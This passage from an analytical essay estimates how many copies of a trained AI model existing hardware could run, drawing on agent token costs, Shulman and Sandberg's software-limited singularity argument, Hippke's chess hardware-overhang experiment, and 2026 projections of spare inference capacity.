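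### Corrections to the simple calculation

The largest correction to the estimate accounts for the tokens that agents read. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real sessions of AI agents writing software. The average request contains about 27,000 input tokens, and a session can last 200 turns. Processing an input token takes about as much arithmetic as writing a new one. If an agent reads 25 tokens for every token it writes, the cluster in the example can run only 4,000 agents.

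Most of that input is text the agent has already processed on earlier turns, so the system can cache the results. When Epoch AI estimates what agents cost, it assumes that 80 percent of the input comes from the cache. On that assumption, the cluster processes six tokens instead of 26 for each token written, and can run about 17,000 agents.

The cache takes up memory, however. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, the open model in its estimate of the world's token supply, imply a cache of about 4 gigabytes for an agent with 128,000 tokens of context. The chips have to read the whole cache for every new token. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3*, long conversations use so much high-bandwidth memory that operators have to move part of the cache to slower memory or to disks.

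Utilisation depends on how many agents share the same chips. To generate a token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, which for Kimi K2.6 means reading 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips can do that in just under a millisecond, and a single read can serve hundreds of agents at once. If too few agents share the rack, its processors are mostly idle while the parameters load. Adding agents increases the rack's total output but slows each agent down. The operator can therefore choose between many slow copies and fewer fast ones, which is why Artificial Analysis tests systems at 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second.

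Epoch AI estimates that one rack can generate 400,000 tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input. If we count input processing, the rack then does about a third of the arithmetic it is rated for, not far below the usual 40 percent in training. So low utilisation needn't reduce the number of copies much, as long as the operator has enough work to fill the rack.

Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6, for example, uses 32 billion of its one trillion parameters. The factor of three still holds if we count only these active parameters. But with fewer active parameters, a developer can train on more tokens with the same compute, and the cluster can then run more copies. The chips still have to store all one trillion parameters, so holding one copy would take at least seven H100s.

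RL adds training compute that the token formula leaves out. If a developer uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining and still finishes in 100 days, it needs twice as many chips, which can run twice as many copies. But RL also teaches models to reason at length, so a copy may write many more tokens to finish the same task. A developer that does a lot of RL already runs a great many copies of the unfinished model to generate attempts at training tasks, so it would have little new to build to run copies of the finished one.

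Each row of this table changes the original example in only the way described:

| Change to the example | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 104,000 |
| Half the utilisation | 52,000 |
| 25 tokens read for each one written, 80 percent from the cache | 17,000 |
| 25 tokens read for each one written, no cache | 4,000 |
| Half the active parameters and twice the training tokens | 208,000 |
| As much RL as pretraining, in the same 100 days | 208,000 |
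| Ten times the training budget | 370,000 |

The clusters of 2026 are much larger than this. Epoch AI's supply estimate for Kimi K2.6 is about 750 output tokens a second per H100-equivalent, with 25,000 tokens of input and no cache. At that rate, Colossus 2 could run 22 million copies. The best closed models cost more to run. GPT-5.5 sells for 7.5 times the price of Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI charges about twice its costs while Kimi's developer charges little more than its own. If so, GPT-5.5 costs almost four times as much to run, and Colossus 2 could run about 6 million copies of it, or only half a million with 128,000 tokens of input. devrandom's estimate of millions of copies is reasonable for the largest sites, but only if the agents don't have to reread very long inputs.

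### When software is the missing ingredient

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued for an abrupt arrival of human-level AI in reply to a popular forecast. According to that forecast, computing power greater than the human brain's will become cheap within a few decades, researchers will probably develop the software within another two decades, and so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The second step is the weak point because, as Sandberg points out in his summary, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in AI.

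They suggested that AI research depends on rare insights that have to come one after another, so ten thousand people working for a year probably can't achieve what a thousand could in ten years. The software might therefore arrive long after the hardware. If price-performance doubles every two years and the insight comes 20 years after a human-level machine becomes affordable, the money needed to buy that first machine will by then buy enough computing for about 1,000 copies.

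The hardware's owner might prefer faster copies to more copies. Salamon (2011) points out that software, unlike a brain, can think faster on faster hardware. A thousandfold speedup would fit a year of human thought into about nine hours. With today's language models, it is easier to use extra hardware to run more copies than to speed up each copy, because a model generates its tokens in sequence and additional chips can speed up each step only by a limited amount.

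Sandberg thought a late, sharp arrival would be dangerous because it would leave little time to make the AI safe and give a large advantage to whoever built it first. He considered two ways to avoid it. Researchers could try to solve the software problem while hardware was still modest, or they could work on brain emulation, which copies the structure of a real brain and might depend more on hardware than on insight. He also mentioned slowing Moore's law, but doubted that anybody would want to.

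The argument needs some adjustment for trained models, because the cluster used to train a model can run thousands of copies of it, even if hardware was the only thing holding the developer back. A delay in software would make this surplus bigger. If price-performance kept growing at its recent rate of 1.35-fold a year, a ten-year delay would multiply the number of copies a given budget could run by about 20.

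Copies could still be scarce if the first human-level AI needed enormous computing power for each task. Suppose it could match a human expert only by making 10,000 attempts at once on every problem. The cluster in the example could then run about ten such experts instead of 104,000. Their number would grow as chips became cheaper and developers got the same results with fewer attempts. This would be much closer to the gradual arrival that Shulman and Sandberg expected from hardware-limited AI.

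### A modern chess program on a 1994 computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke tried to measure how much more old hardware could have done with better software. He used chess because Elo ratings provide a common scale of strength and there are decades of records. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, whose rating was about 2850. Hippke asked how slow a computer running a modern program could be and still play at Kasparov's level.

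Hippke took Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, and limited how many positions it could examine in a game. The program then played 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older programs with known ratings. Using published measurements of how fast Stockfish runs on various machines, he converted the number of positions into processor speed and matched each speed to the year a processor that fast came out.

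At full speed, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400. It played at Kasparov's level when limited to 68 million instructions per second, slightly less than a 486 desktop processor from 1994 could run. With modern software, a desktop computer could have matched him three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke estimated the overhang at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

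Hippke did not run the program on a real 486, and some details make the estimate a little too high. The experiment gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on such machines. Old processors also examine fewer than half as many positions per instruction as new ones. He thinks these effects are worth perhaps a year or two of hardware progress, so the main result holds.

The gap depended on the hardware and the type of program. The modern program's advantage shrank on still slower machines, such as the 386. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000 on old processors. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where the Transformer's advantage was smallest in the smallest experiments.

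In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke later tried the opposite test, taking up a question from the AI researcher Paul Christiano about running an old program on a modern machine. That test concerns how much of the progress came from hardware. The original experiment is more relevant to an overhang because it shows what new software could do with machines that already existed.

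Chess may not be typical, though. LessWrong's entry on computing overhang gives a much larger example. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a standard production-planning problem. Better hardware made them about 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms accounted for the other factor of 43,000. At the other extreme, a reader of Hippke's post pointed out that adding whole numbers never had an overhang, because the obvious method is close to the best possible. Nobody knows where general intelligence falls between these cases.

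The same reader objected that the experiment shows an overhang in 1997, not one today. Hippke's guess that future algorithms will use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times better is an extrapolation from the past. It might be right, but we can measure this kind of overhang only after someone has found the better algorithms.

Chess is also poor evidence for a sudden arrival. The abrupt arrival Shulman and Sandberg describe requires the last missing insight to improve performance greatly by itself. The reader described the improvements since Deep Blue as fairly small tricks, such as better opening libraries and faster ways to represent the board. Programmers found these tricks over many years, so they exploited the hardware's unused potential gradually.

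### Does this overhang exist in 2026?

Hardware for running AI agents is growing even faster than hardware for training. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold while their computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. The capacity figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as FLOP per second (Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026).

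Newer chips probably explain the difference. Artificial Analysis found that Blackwell systems could serve far more agents than the previous generation, both per chip and per megawatt. The comparison somewhat favours Blackwell, because Nvidia tuned some of those systems itself while Artificial Analysis set up the older one. If the switch to Blackwell produced much of the growth, growth may slow once most buyers have switched.

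These chips were in use during the compute crunch of 2026, but language models may have been using surprisingly few of them. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second, including input. Epoch itself estimates that the world's newest Blackwell systems could process about 156 billion a second when running Kimi K2.6 with 25,000-token inputs. Even if the average model needed four times as much compute per token, processing the world's tokens would have taken only about 13 percent of those systems' capacity.

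The comparison is rough, since demand has peaks and has been growing quickly, but it suggests that much of the hardware was doing other work. Someone with a valuable enough model could bid for that hardware. At API prices (what developers charge other companies for using a model), an agent writing 50 tokens a second costs $0.72 an hour with Kimi K2.6 and $5.40 with GPT-5.5, plus the charge for input. If a new model could replace a skilled professional at anything like that price, its owner could afford to pay much more for computing than most current users can.

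A developer can load a new model onto the servers that already run its older models, without having to outbid anyone for them. In 2026, however, the new copies mostly replace copies of a model that was nearly as good. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index from 169 to 174 in November. That is about four months of progress at the pace since reasoning models appeared. Society already had a large number of AI agents, and some of them became somewhat more capable. Shulman and Sandberg worried about a scenario in which no such agents existed before the breakthrough.

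In 2026, existing hardware can quickly run millions of copies of a new model, and in that sense there is an inference overhang. But this causes an abrupt change only if the new model is far better than the one it replaces. That might happen if a long pause were followed by one enormous training run, or if a company kept its best models to itself for a year and then released the latest one.

Developers could also use the copies for their own research, and have begun to. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured the value of the agents' work for OpenAI's researchers at API prices. Monthly doubling would mean 4,000-fold growth in a year, so it can't last long. The agents compete for chips with paying customers and with the experiments they help to run, so a lab that used all its chips to run a million AI researchers would have none left to test their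 ideas.

Capacity may become less scarce by the end of 2027. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. Agents based on the best models, running day and night, could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. A week has 4.2 times as many hours as a 40-hour working week, so that is about 33 million to 170 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the figure is 1.9 billion. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

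Li and Bye doubt there will be enough paid work for all these agents. If only a fifth of the computing power served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, but the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Prices might fall enough to attract more customers, and delays in building data centers might keep some chips out of use. Otherwise there would be a glut of computing power, and a new model that could do many more kinds of paid work could spread to tens of millions of copies without any new chips.
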